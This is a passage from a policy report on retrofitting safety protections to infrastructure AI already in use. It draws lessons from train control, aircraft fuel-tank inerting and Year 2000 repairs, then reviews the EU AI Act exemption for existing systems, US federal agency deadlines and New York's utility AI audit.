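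In July 2008 the FAA ordered airlines to fit fuel-tank inerting systems, or something equally effective, to about 2,730 existing passenger aircraft. They had to finish half of each fleet by 2014 and the rest by 2017, with an extra year for some. Existing cargo aircraft were exempt. The airlines paid for the installation, which the FAA estimated would cost $92,000 to $311,000 per aircraft, depending on its size. At those prices, the total for all the aircraft would be between $250 million and $850 million.

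The dispute was about the benefits. Fuel tank explosions are so rare that nobody could measure their rate with much confidence, and nobody knew how many the 2001 rule would already prevent. The FAA assumed about half, while industry groups thought it would be more. The estimated benefits also depended on the dollar value assigned to each prevented death, which the US transport department raised from $3 million to $5.8 million in February 2008.

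A simplified example, which isn't the FAA's own calculation, shows how far these assumptions can move the answer. Suppose that a programme costs $1 billion, and that without either rule there would be one explosion that kills 230 people. Leaving out the aircraft and any discounting, the benefit of inerting would be:

| Share of explosions the spark rule already prevents | Benefit at $3 million per life | Benefit at $5.8 million per life |
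|---|---|---|
| None | $690 million | $1,334 million |
| Half | $345 million | $667 million |
| 90% | $69 million | $133 million |

Only one of the six results exceeds the cost. But if two explosions were likely instead of one, the middle figure on the right would rise to $1,334 million and inerting would pay for itself. The invented utility's calculations for model B are just as sensitive to a probability nobody can measure.

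Centre fuel tanks exploded on three airliners between 1990 and 2001, and no similar airliner explosion appears to have followed. Luck alone seems unlikely to explain such a long gap, but the two remedies overlapped, so it is hard to say how much inerting helped. The main deadline fell 21 years after the accident.

### The Year 2000 repairs

Many old computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 2000 as 1900. A bank's software might calculate a century of interest, or a pension system might calculate a negative age for a retired worker. Programmers had known about the problem for decades, but the approaching date forced them to act. No government could postpone it or exempt old software from it.

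Work on the Year 2000 bug followed roughly the same order as an AI retrofit. Organisations listed and ranked their systems, then concentrated on those they couldn't do without. The US government had more than 6,000 systems that it called mission-critical. For each system, the owner decided whether to repair it, replace it, retire it or leave it alone. Engineers tested repairs by setting the clock forward on a copy of the system and running it past midnight on 31 December. Staff also prepared to work without the computers in case the repairs failed.

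Suppliers were reluctant to tell customers what they had found about Year 2000 readiness because they feared lawsuits if they were wrong. In 1998 Congress limited their liability for such statements when made in good faith, so that companies could share test results. An operator asking about an AI model today may meet the same reluctance.

The owners of affected systems paid for most of the Year 2000 repairs. The US Commerce Department estimated the American total at about $100 billion, including more than $8 billion for the federal government. Some of that money went to replacing equipment that was due for replacement anyway. Some of it paid for repairs that only postponed the problem. A common shortcut made programs treat the years 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and a few systems that still used it failed in January 2020.

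Few serious computer failures occurred on 1 January 2000. In one of the worst known cases, a computer at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave about 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The error was easy to miss because the system kept running, and staff didn't discover it until May.

People still disagree about whether the spending on Y2K was necessary. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of it was wasted. Countries that started late and spent little, such as Italy, had few problems, and so did many small firms that did almost nothing. If the danger had been as great as people claimed, they should have suffered far more. Quiggin thought that for many systems it would have been cheaper to wait and fix whatever broke.

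A US Senate committee that reviewed the outcome in 2000 defended the effort. It pointed out that some less-prepared countries depended less on computers, and that countries that started late could use the repairs and lessons of those that had started earlier. Defenders also stress that testing found real faults, including some that would have stopped important services.

Each side is probably right about some systems. Italy's experience is good evidence against expensive checks on unimportant software, but much weaker evidence about a large bank's payment system, where fixing a fault after it appeared might have taken weeks. A record of the faults that testing found in each system, and of what each fault would have done if left unrepaired, would settle the question, but few organisations published one. An operator retrofitting AI should keep such a record from the start, because a manager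 who sees no accidents afterwards may conclude that the work was unnecessary.

### Comparing the five cases

| | Trigger | Existing equipment | Who paid | Delay | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train braking | Chatsworth collision, 2008 | Railroads had to refit it | Railroads, with public grants and loans | 50 years from the NTSB's first recommendation, 12 from the law | 154 past accidents judged preventable; effect since 2020 uncertain |
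| Medical devices | Injuries from implants and contraceptives | Stayed on sale, and new devices could follow by comparison | Manufacturers; patients carried the risk | 43 years to clear the backlog | Recall rates can't isolate the law's effect |
| Coal plants | Public concern about air pollution | Exempt unless substantially modified | Owners and customers; people downwind before that | 25 years to a national sulphur limit for old plants | Sulphur dioxide down 36% from 1990 to 2004 |
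| Fuel tanks | TWA 800 explosion, 1996 | Airlines refitted passenger aircraft in stages | Airlines | 21 years from the accident, 9 from the rule | No similar explosion known since 2001 |
| Year 2000 | A fixed date | Owners repaired, replaced or left it | Owners | None after the deadline | Few serious failures; how many the repairs prevented is disputed |

When a rule explicitly covered equipment already in use and set a deadline, the work took 9 years for fuel tanks and 12 for trains. When lawmakers exempted old equipment and expected the exemption to be temporary, it lasted for decades. Old medical devices stayed on the easier route by default while the FDA was busy with other work, so nobody had to justify keeping them there.

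The accidents seem to have had more influence than the cost estimates. Congress required PTC weeks after 25 people died, although the FRA had told it four years earlier that the costs outweighed the direct safety benefits. It kept the requirement after the FRA later estimated the costs at almost 20 times the benefits. Reacting to accidents is a poor way to choose priorities, because the most visible accident may not be the most likely one. But the estimates were also shaky, and regulators could not have had reliable figures on fuel tank explosions until several more had happened.

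Five cases are too few to show how often late safety measures succeed, and these five are a biased sample. People remember them because a disaster or a famous deadline drew attention and left good records. The list leaves out technologies that their makers quietly fixed early and those that nobody ever fixed. Four of the five are American. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Status Report* (2015) notes that Germany, Britain and France had had some form of automatic train control since the 1930s, so the long American delay wasn't inevitable. The refits that took 9 and 12 years therefore show how long such work can take, but they are a poor basis for predicting how long it will take for AI.

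### What carries over to AI

Adding protection around old equipment is the approach that transfers best. PTC left the signals in place, and inerting left the fuel tanks in place, just as limits on the chlorine dose can leave model B in place. Such protection can still fail once installed, as it has on foreign railways. After a fatal derailment in Japan in 2005, an audit described by the Congressional Research Service found that the speeds that triggered automatic control on many curves were too high to prevent a derailment. In Spain, where 79 people died in a 2013 crash, staff had turned off the train's control system because it wasn't working properly. A regulator who checked only whether the equipment was installed would have missed both problems.

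Exemptions for old AI also need an end date. The EU has exempted some AI already in use unless its design changes significantly, which resembles the American rule for coal plants. Such a rule could discourage operators from accepting updates that make the model safer, because accepting them would end the exemption. If the rule treated every update as routine, a supplier could replace the whole model a piece at a time without losing the exemption. An exemption that expires on a fixed date, whether or not the model changes, avoids much of this problem. Inspectors should be able to find that date in the operator's inventory, along with the name of whoever has to act before it.

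A deadline is credible only if the service can keep running when the deadline is enforced. Congress could hardly enforce the 2015 deadline for PTC when doing so would have stopped commuter trains and shipments of chemicals that water companies needed. A regulator would face the same choice if the invented utility could no longer set its chlorine dose without model B. It would make sense to set an earlier deadline for proving that staff can run the plant by hand. Once they can, the regulator can order the utility to switch off an unassured model, and customers will still have safe water.

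Other lessons from trains and aircraft apply less well to AI because AI changes faster. Apart from wear, a fuel tank changes little between inspections, but the supplier of a hosted model, such as the one that advises the utility's operators on alarms, may change it every month. In June 2024, by contrast, 21 railroads jointly asked for approval of a single new version of the onboard PTC software, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroads' Joint Request To Amend Their Positive Train Control Safety Plans* (2024). The regulator has 45 days to decide on such a request, according to Railway Age's *FRA Issues Final Rule on Revised PTC Reporting*. A supplier that changed a hosted model every 30 days would replace each version before a 45-day review of it ended.

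A regulator could require suppliers to keep a version available long enough to review it, or could approve a range of changes in advance, as the FDA does for some medical devices. Joint applications would also help, since a hundred utilities that use the same model shouldn't each have to test it from scratch, though each would still need to test it with its own pumps and sensors.

Remote software updates make some repairs much easier. Airlines had to take aircraft out of service to fit inerting equipment, whereas Tesla could send its Autopilot update to two million cars. A deadline of 9 or 12 years would therefore be far too long for a change that a supplier can make remotely, but more reasonable for fitting new sensors or manual controls at hundreds of old water plants. Remote updates can also spread a fault to every customer in an hour, as CrowdStrike's did, so a short deadline should still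 leave time for a staged release.

AI differs most from these earlier technologies in having fewer tests with clear results. An engineer can measure the oxygen in a fuel tank, check whether a train stops before a red signal, or set a computer's clock to 31 December 1999. Such a test may not prove that the whole system is safe, but competent engineers will usually agree on whether it passed. There is no agreed procedure for showing that a dosing model will work well in a storm unlike any in its records, or that a language model will give good advice about an alarm it was not trained on.

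Regulators can avoid part of this problem by testing the protection instead of the model. The test reading for model B's monitor, for example, gives a clear pass or fail, and regulators could reasonably require such a test of every plant soon. For a language model that only gives advice, a rule could require limited permissions and timed drills without the model, and an inspector can check both. A rule requiring operators to prove that the advice itself is safe would have to wait for better tests, because until then operators would satisfy it with paperwork.

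## Rules that now reach AI already in use

A regulator can demand a test or a drill only if the law covers the AI that operators have already installed. The European Union's rules do not apply to most of that AI until its design changes. The US government has told its own agencies to bring their riskiest AI up to standard or stop using it. New York's utility regulator has begun by asking utilities what AI they have.

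### The European exemption and its dates

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to AI that it classes as high-risk. Suppliers of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, and put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements. Organisations that use the system must assign people to oversee it, keep its logs, and suspend its use if they think it has become dangerous.

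Article 111 covers high-risk systems that are already on the market or in service. It originally exempted those that got there before 2 August 2026, unless their design later changed significantly. In July 2026 legislators postponed the high-risk duties and tied the exemption to the new starting dates. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that made these changes, sets them as follows:

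| High-risk AI | Duties begin | Systems from before that date |
|---|---|---|
| Safety components in water, gas, heating, electricity, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure | 2 December 2027 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
| AI in products that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices | 2 August 2028 | Exempt until their design changes significantly |
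| Either kind, if intended for use by public authorities | As above | Must comply by 2 August 2030, changed or not |

The postponement therefore gave water and power companies another 16 months to install AI that will be exempt, and gave medical device makers another two years. Railways and aircraft mostly come under their own safety laws, which legislators are supposed to align with the Act later.

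The exemption also covers some AI that has not yet been sold, because it depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. If a supplier sells one copy of a dosing model in November 2027, it can install more copies in other plants in 2035 without any of the new duties, as long as the design stays the same.

The 2030 deadline may be hard to apply to utilities because the Act doesn't define "public authority". A city department that runs the waterworks is presumably one, but it is less clear whether a city-owned company is. Exempt systems remain subject to the Act's bans and to other laws, so water treated using an old dosing model must still meet drinking-water standards.

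### Which infrastructure AI is high-risk

Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers infrastructure AI only if it is a "safety component". Under the amended definition, a component can qualify if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, efficiency or non-safety aspects of performance doesn't qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

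If the invented water utility were in the EU, model B, which sets the chlorine dose, would probably be a safety component, because a wrong dose could make people ill. This would probably be true even if its supplier described it as software for saving chemicals. Model C, which advises on alarms, looks more like user assistance and probably isn't a safety component, provided that staff really do make the decisions.

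Model A is the hardest to classify because it can affect the chlorine only through its hidden link to model B. Model A's supplier couldn't have known about that link when classifying the product. The utility's dependency map would be the best evidence that model A belongs in the high-risk group.

An explanatory passage in the original Act describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but aren't necessary for it to function, such as water pressure monitoring. By that description, an AI monitor that guards against a bad dose would count as a safety component, but model B, which does the dosing, might not. The 2026 definition suggests that model B does count, because it includes anything whose failure is dangerous. That seems the better reading, since otherwise the law would regulate the monitor more strictly than the dosing model it checks.

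### Whether a safety retrofit ends the exemption

An owner who loses the exemption by improving a model has a reason to leave it alone, as American power companies had with old coal plants. How serious this is for AI depends on what counts as a significant change in design, which Article 111 doesn't define. The original Act's explanatory notes treat the phrase as equivalent in substance to "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the supplier didn't plan for in the first conformity assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The definition appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

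This definition fits old AI badly. Model B never had a conformity assessment, so its supplier can't have planned any change in one. Nobody has established whether Model B complies with the Act, so it is difficult to say whether a change affects its compliance. "Affects" could also cover a change that improves compliance.

The table gives the most likely result for each kind of retrofit after December 2027. The duties haven't begun, so no court has tested these readings.

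| Change at the utility | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| Inventory, safety case or staff drills | Exemption continues, since the model is the same |
| Conventional monitor and simple controller outside model B | Exemption probably continues |
| Monitor that itself uses AI | Model B may stay exempt, but the monitor is probably a new high-risk system |
| Retraining model B on new river data | Uncertain |
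| Rebuilding model B | Exemption ends |
| Replacing model B with another product first sold before the cut-off | The replacement is exempt too, if its design hasn't changed |

The worry is therefore exaggerated for the cheapest and most useful protections. An operator can write a safety case, train staff and put a simple limit around the model without changing the model's design. The Act even gives operators a reason to prefer a simple monitor to one that uses AI.

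The worry is much more realistic for retraining. Suppose that a retrained version of model B would cost $0.1 million and save $0.3 million over ten years in chemicals and avoided accidents. The utility would gladly accept it for the net gain of $0.2 million. But if accepting it also brought $1 million of compliance work, the utility would lose $0.8 million. It would have to wait and combine five such updates to break even, and customers would meanwhile drink water dosed by the older version. A large improvement could still be worth making despite the compliance work. The limits on model B, for example, are worth $2.8 million more than they cost, so the utility should add them even if a court decided that they ended the exemption.

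Only changes made on or after 2 December 2027 can end the exemption, so a utility could retrain or even rebuild model B before then without losing the exemption. An operator considering a major retrofit has a good reason to do it in the next year, but not to skip the staged release.

A utility that makes a substantial modification itself can also become the system's legal provider, with the duties of a supplier. The original supplier must then hand over the technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. In 2026, the European Union made refusal punishable by a fine. A supplier can avoid these obligations if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The extra work may be daunting for a utility with a handful of engineers, but a legal right to the documents might justify some of it if the utility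 has spent months trying to find out what data its model was trained on.

### The charge that it is a loophole

Critics call Article 111 a loophole because a private operator can keep using an unassessed high-risk system indefinitely. The clause also rewards suppliers who rush products onto the market before the cut-off, and it favours systems from before the Act, which are the least likely to have a safety case.

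The exemption also covers incident reporting. Suppliers of high-risk AI must normally report serious incidents, which include "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, according to Osborne Clarke's copy of the definitions. Suppliers of exempt systems have no such duty under the Act. Other laws may require the utility to report the disruption, but regulators could still miss that the same model had failed in other countries.

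Legislators wrote in the notes to the 2024 Act that they wanted legal certainty, time for operators to adapt, and continuity for services that already used AI. In 2026 they added that technical standards were late and that governments had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. These are good reasons for a delay, since an operator can't follow an unfinished standard or safely withdraw a dosing model overnight.

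Missing standards and staff who cannot dose by hand are weaker reasons for a permanent exemption than for a temporary one, because standards will eventually arrive and staff can learn. Legislators set a 2030 deadline for public authorities, citing public accountability. Customers of a private water company face the same danger from a bad dose, so it is hard to see why their utility should never have a deadline.

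The exemption will probably end sooner for hosted models, because their suppliers can hardly leave the design unchanged for ten years. Software on an isolated plant server, the kind most likely to control a pump, can easily stay the same for that long.

### Comply or stop

In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21. It covers federal agencies' "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum safeguards in place for each such use, including those already running, or stop it. The memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so it covers a veterans' hospital but not a private water company.

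The safeguards resemble the steps of a retrofit. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* lists testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes, a way to appeal against decisions, and a way for users to give feedback. After the deadline, its reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared the answers with the agencies' published inventories. Some of the results:

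| Agency | What changed | What was still missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them | How good the safeguards are |
| NASA | Published a record for its one high-impact use | Monitoring plan unfinished; no independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use that had been in a pilot | No appeal process recorded for the other two |
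| Environmental Protection Agency | Relabelled a records system as not high-impact | Its one deployed high-impact use didn't meet every requirement |
| Energy | Relabelled both of its deployed high-impact uses | Gave FedScoop no explanation |

The Veterans Affairs entry is the best evidence that a deadline can affect AI already in use on a large scale. It covers 90 uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and the department had to account for every one. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. But filling in a field is much easier than building a fail-safe, and FedScoop's survey couldn't check whether the entries reflected actual safeguards.

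The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice and Homeland Security had published no update and didn't respond to FedScoop. They may have done some of the work without publishing it. Homeland Security had been under a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But the agencies had had a year's notice, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that similar requirements dated from March 2024. The survey is from April 2026, and some agencies may have caught up since.

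An agency can ask for a waiver if a safeguard would create "an unacceptable impediment" to a critical operation. FedScoop found very few waivers. In one case, the Department of Energy waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it arguably didn't need the waiver.

Agencies may have used few waivers because they found the safeguards manageable, or because they could avoid them more easily by relabeling a use. An agency has to justify a waiver for a particular system and report it, but it can relabel a use by changing one entry in its inventory.

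### Telling a fix from a new label

A new label may be correct. The uses relabelled at the Energy Department included two versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. If staff used them mainly for drafting and summarising, they probably never belonged in the high-impact group, and an appeal process for them would have wasted time. But relabelling a model that decides which patient a doctor sees first would be a serious evasion.

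When an agency reclassifies an AI system, an inspector can first ask what else changed. If the AI still does the same job for the same people, the agency should be able to explain what was wrong with the old classification. If the agency says the job has changed, the inspector should look for a withdrawn permission, a new approval step or a revised procedure that predates the reclassification.

The utility could call Model B "advisory" after adding a button for an operator to approve each dose. But if the log then showed 288 approvals a day, most of them within three seconds and none refused, the change would exist only on paper, and the model would still be setting the dose. The inspector would learn more from that log than from the inventory.

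The inspector can check a retired system with the same removal records and login test used for any other model. A use described as "back to pre-deployment" is still deployed if it affects any real patient or customer.

For uses that kept their label, the inspector should pick some completed records and ask for a demonstration. If a record lists a fail-safe, someone should be able to trigger it. If nine of an agency's 90 records are false, checking ten at random gives the inspector a 67% chance of finding at least one false record, and checking 25 gives a 95% chance. An openly reported gap, such as NASA's unfinished monitoring plan, is a better sign than 90 identical entries.

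Correcting honest mistakes should sometimes raise a system's risk level, so if every correction in the month before a deadline lowers it, the inspector should examine all of them. The reclassifications that FedScoop describes at the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency all lowered the risk level, but three cases are too few to establish a pattern.

Even a thorough inspector depends on the operator's logs, which may be poor. An expert quoted in the Utility Dive industry newsletter *Google supersizes PJM VPP* (2026) said that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. An operator that can't reconstruct this can't prove that a fix is real. Keeping the model's inputs, outputs and version together would be an inexpensive first step.

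European regulators will also face relabelling. Whether a system has a safety purpose depends on what its supplier intended, so suppliers have an incentive to describe the purpose as efficiency. A supplier can also argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk in practice. It must register that decision, but since the 2026 amendment it no longer has to summarise its reasons in the entry. The rule about dangerous failures is the main protection against relabelling, because it depends on what happens when the system fails, however the supplier describes it.

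### New York's order to report

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered an audit of AI at gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). The commission said the extent of AI in the state's utilities "remains unclear". Utility Dive (2026) reports that the commission was worried about false output, bias, cyberattacks, faulty configuration and brittleness, which means a system can fail when conditions change slightly.

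Each utility must file a complete inventory of its AI uses and its AI policies and procedures. The commission will judge those policies against commonly accepted frameworks for governing AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that utilities must report twice a year and state the type of model they use, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The first filings were due within 60 days, or by about 16 November if the period began on the day of the vote. National Grid, one of the larger utilities, said it would provide its inventory.

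The order defines AI broadly, as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. That would include model B even if its supplier called it "optimisation". It might also include an ordinary statistical forecast that a utility has used since the 1990s, so the commission could end up with thousands of entries of little interest. For a first count, including too many systems is probably better than missing some.

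A reporting rule suits retrofits because it covers both old and new AI, so a utility has no exemption to lose by improving a model. It is also easy enough to impose before regulators agree on how to test AI. The commission can compare filings to find omissions. If five utilities report AI in the same outage software and a sixth customer of that supplier doesn't, the sixth has probably missed it.

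Reporting alone would let a utility describe a dangerous system accurately twice a year and never fix it, so the commission would have to follow the reports with an order to act. A plain list would also miss links such as the one between models A and B. The commission could ask for dependency maps of the systems that control equipment, but it would have to keep them confidential because they would help an attacker.

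A supplier that gives 60 days' notice could retire one version of a hosted model and then its successor in the six months between reports. The commission could therefore ask utilities for immediate notice whenever they change a model that controls equipment or advises on alarms, and leave everything else to the regular report.

### Other American rules

Some binding rules already apply to AI in infrastructure, though they weren't written for it. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets mandatory standards for the large-scale power grid, subject to approval by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Its cybersecurity standards require utilities to record the software versions in use on the more important grid control systems, and to authorise and document changes. This covers a forecasting model on one of those systems just like any other program. An inspector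 could use the records to find out when the model changed, but not whether its forecasts were good. A model hosted outside the control network might not appear in the records.

EEPower's *Arizona's AI docket previews what utilities will need to prove* argues that no federal rulebook exists for AI in utility operations and that FERC and NERC are years away from agreeing on one. It predicts that state commissions will move faster and that the first framework will become a template for the rest.

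Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computing equipment, but it also requires anyone whose AI controls critical infrastructure to develop a risk management policy. The policy must take account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards institute, NIST. The operator writes the policy after deploying the system, which is unusual and suits a retrofit. But an operator could have a reasonable policy without ever having tried to run the plant by hand.

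Arizona's regulator is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 one of its members opened an inquiry into AI in the daily running of energy and water systems, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026). The inquiry's title refers to delivering energy and water "more efficiently and reliably", so the commission is interested in promoting AI as well as controlling it. The inquiry doesn't oblige utilities to change anything, but the commission can use it to ask for evidence from systems already in service before encouraging utilities to buy more.
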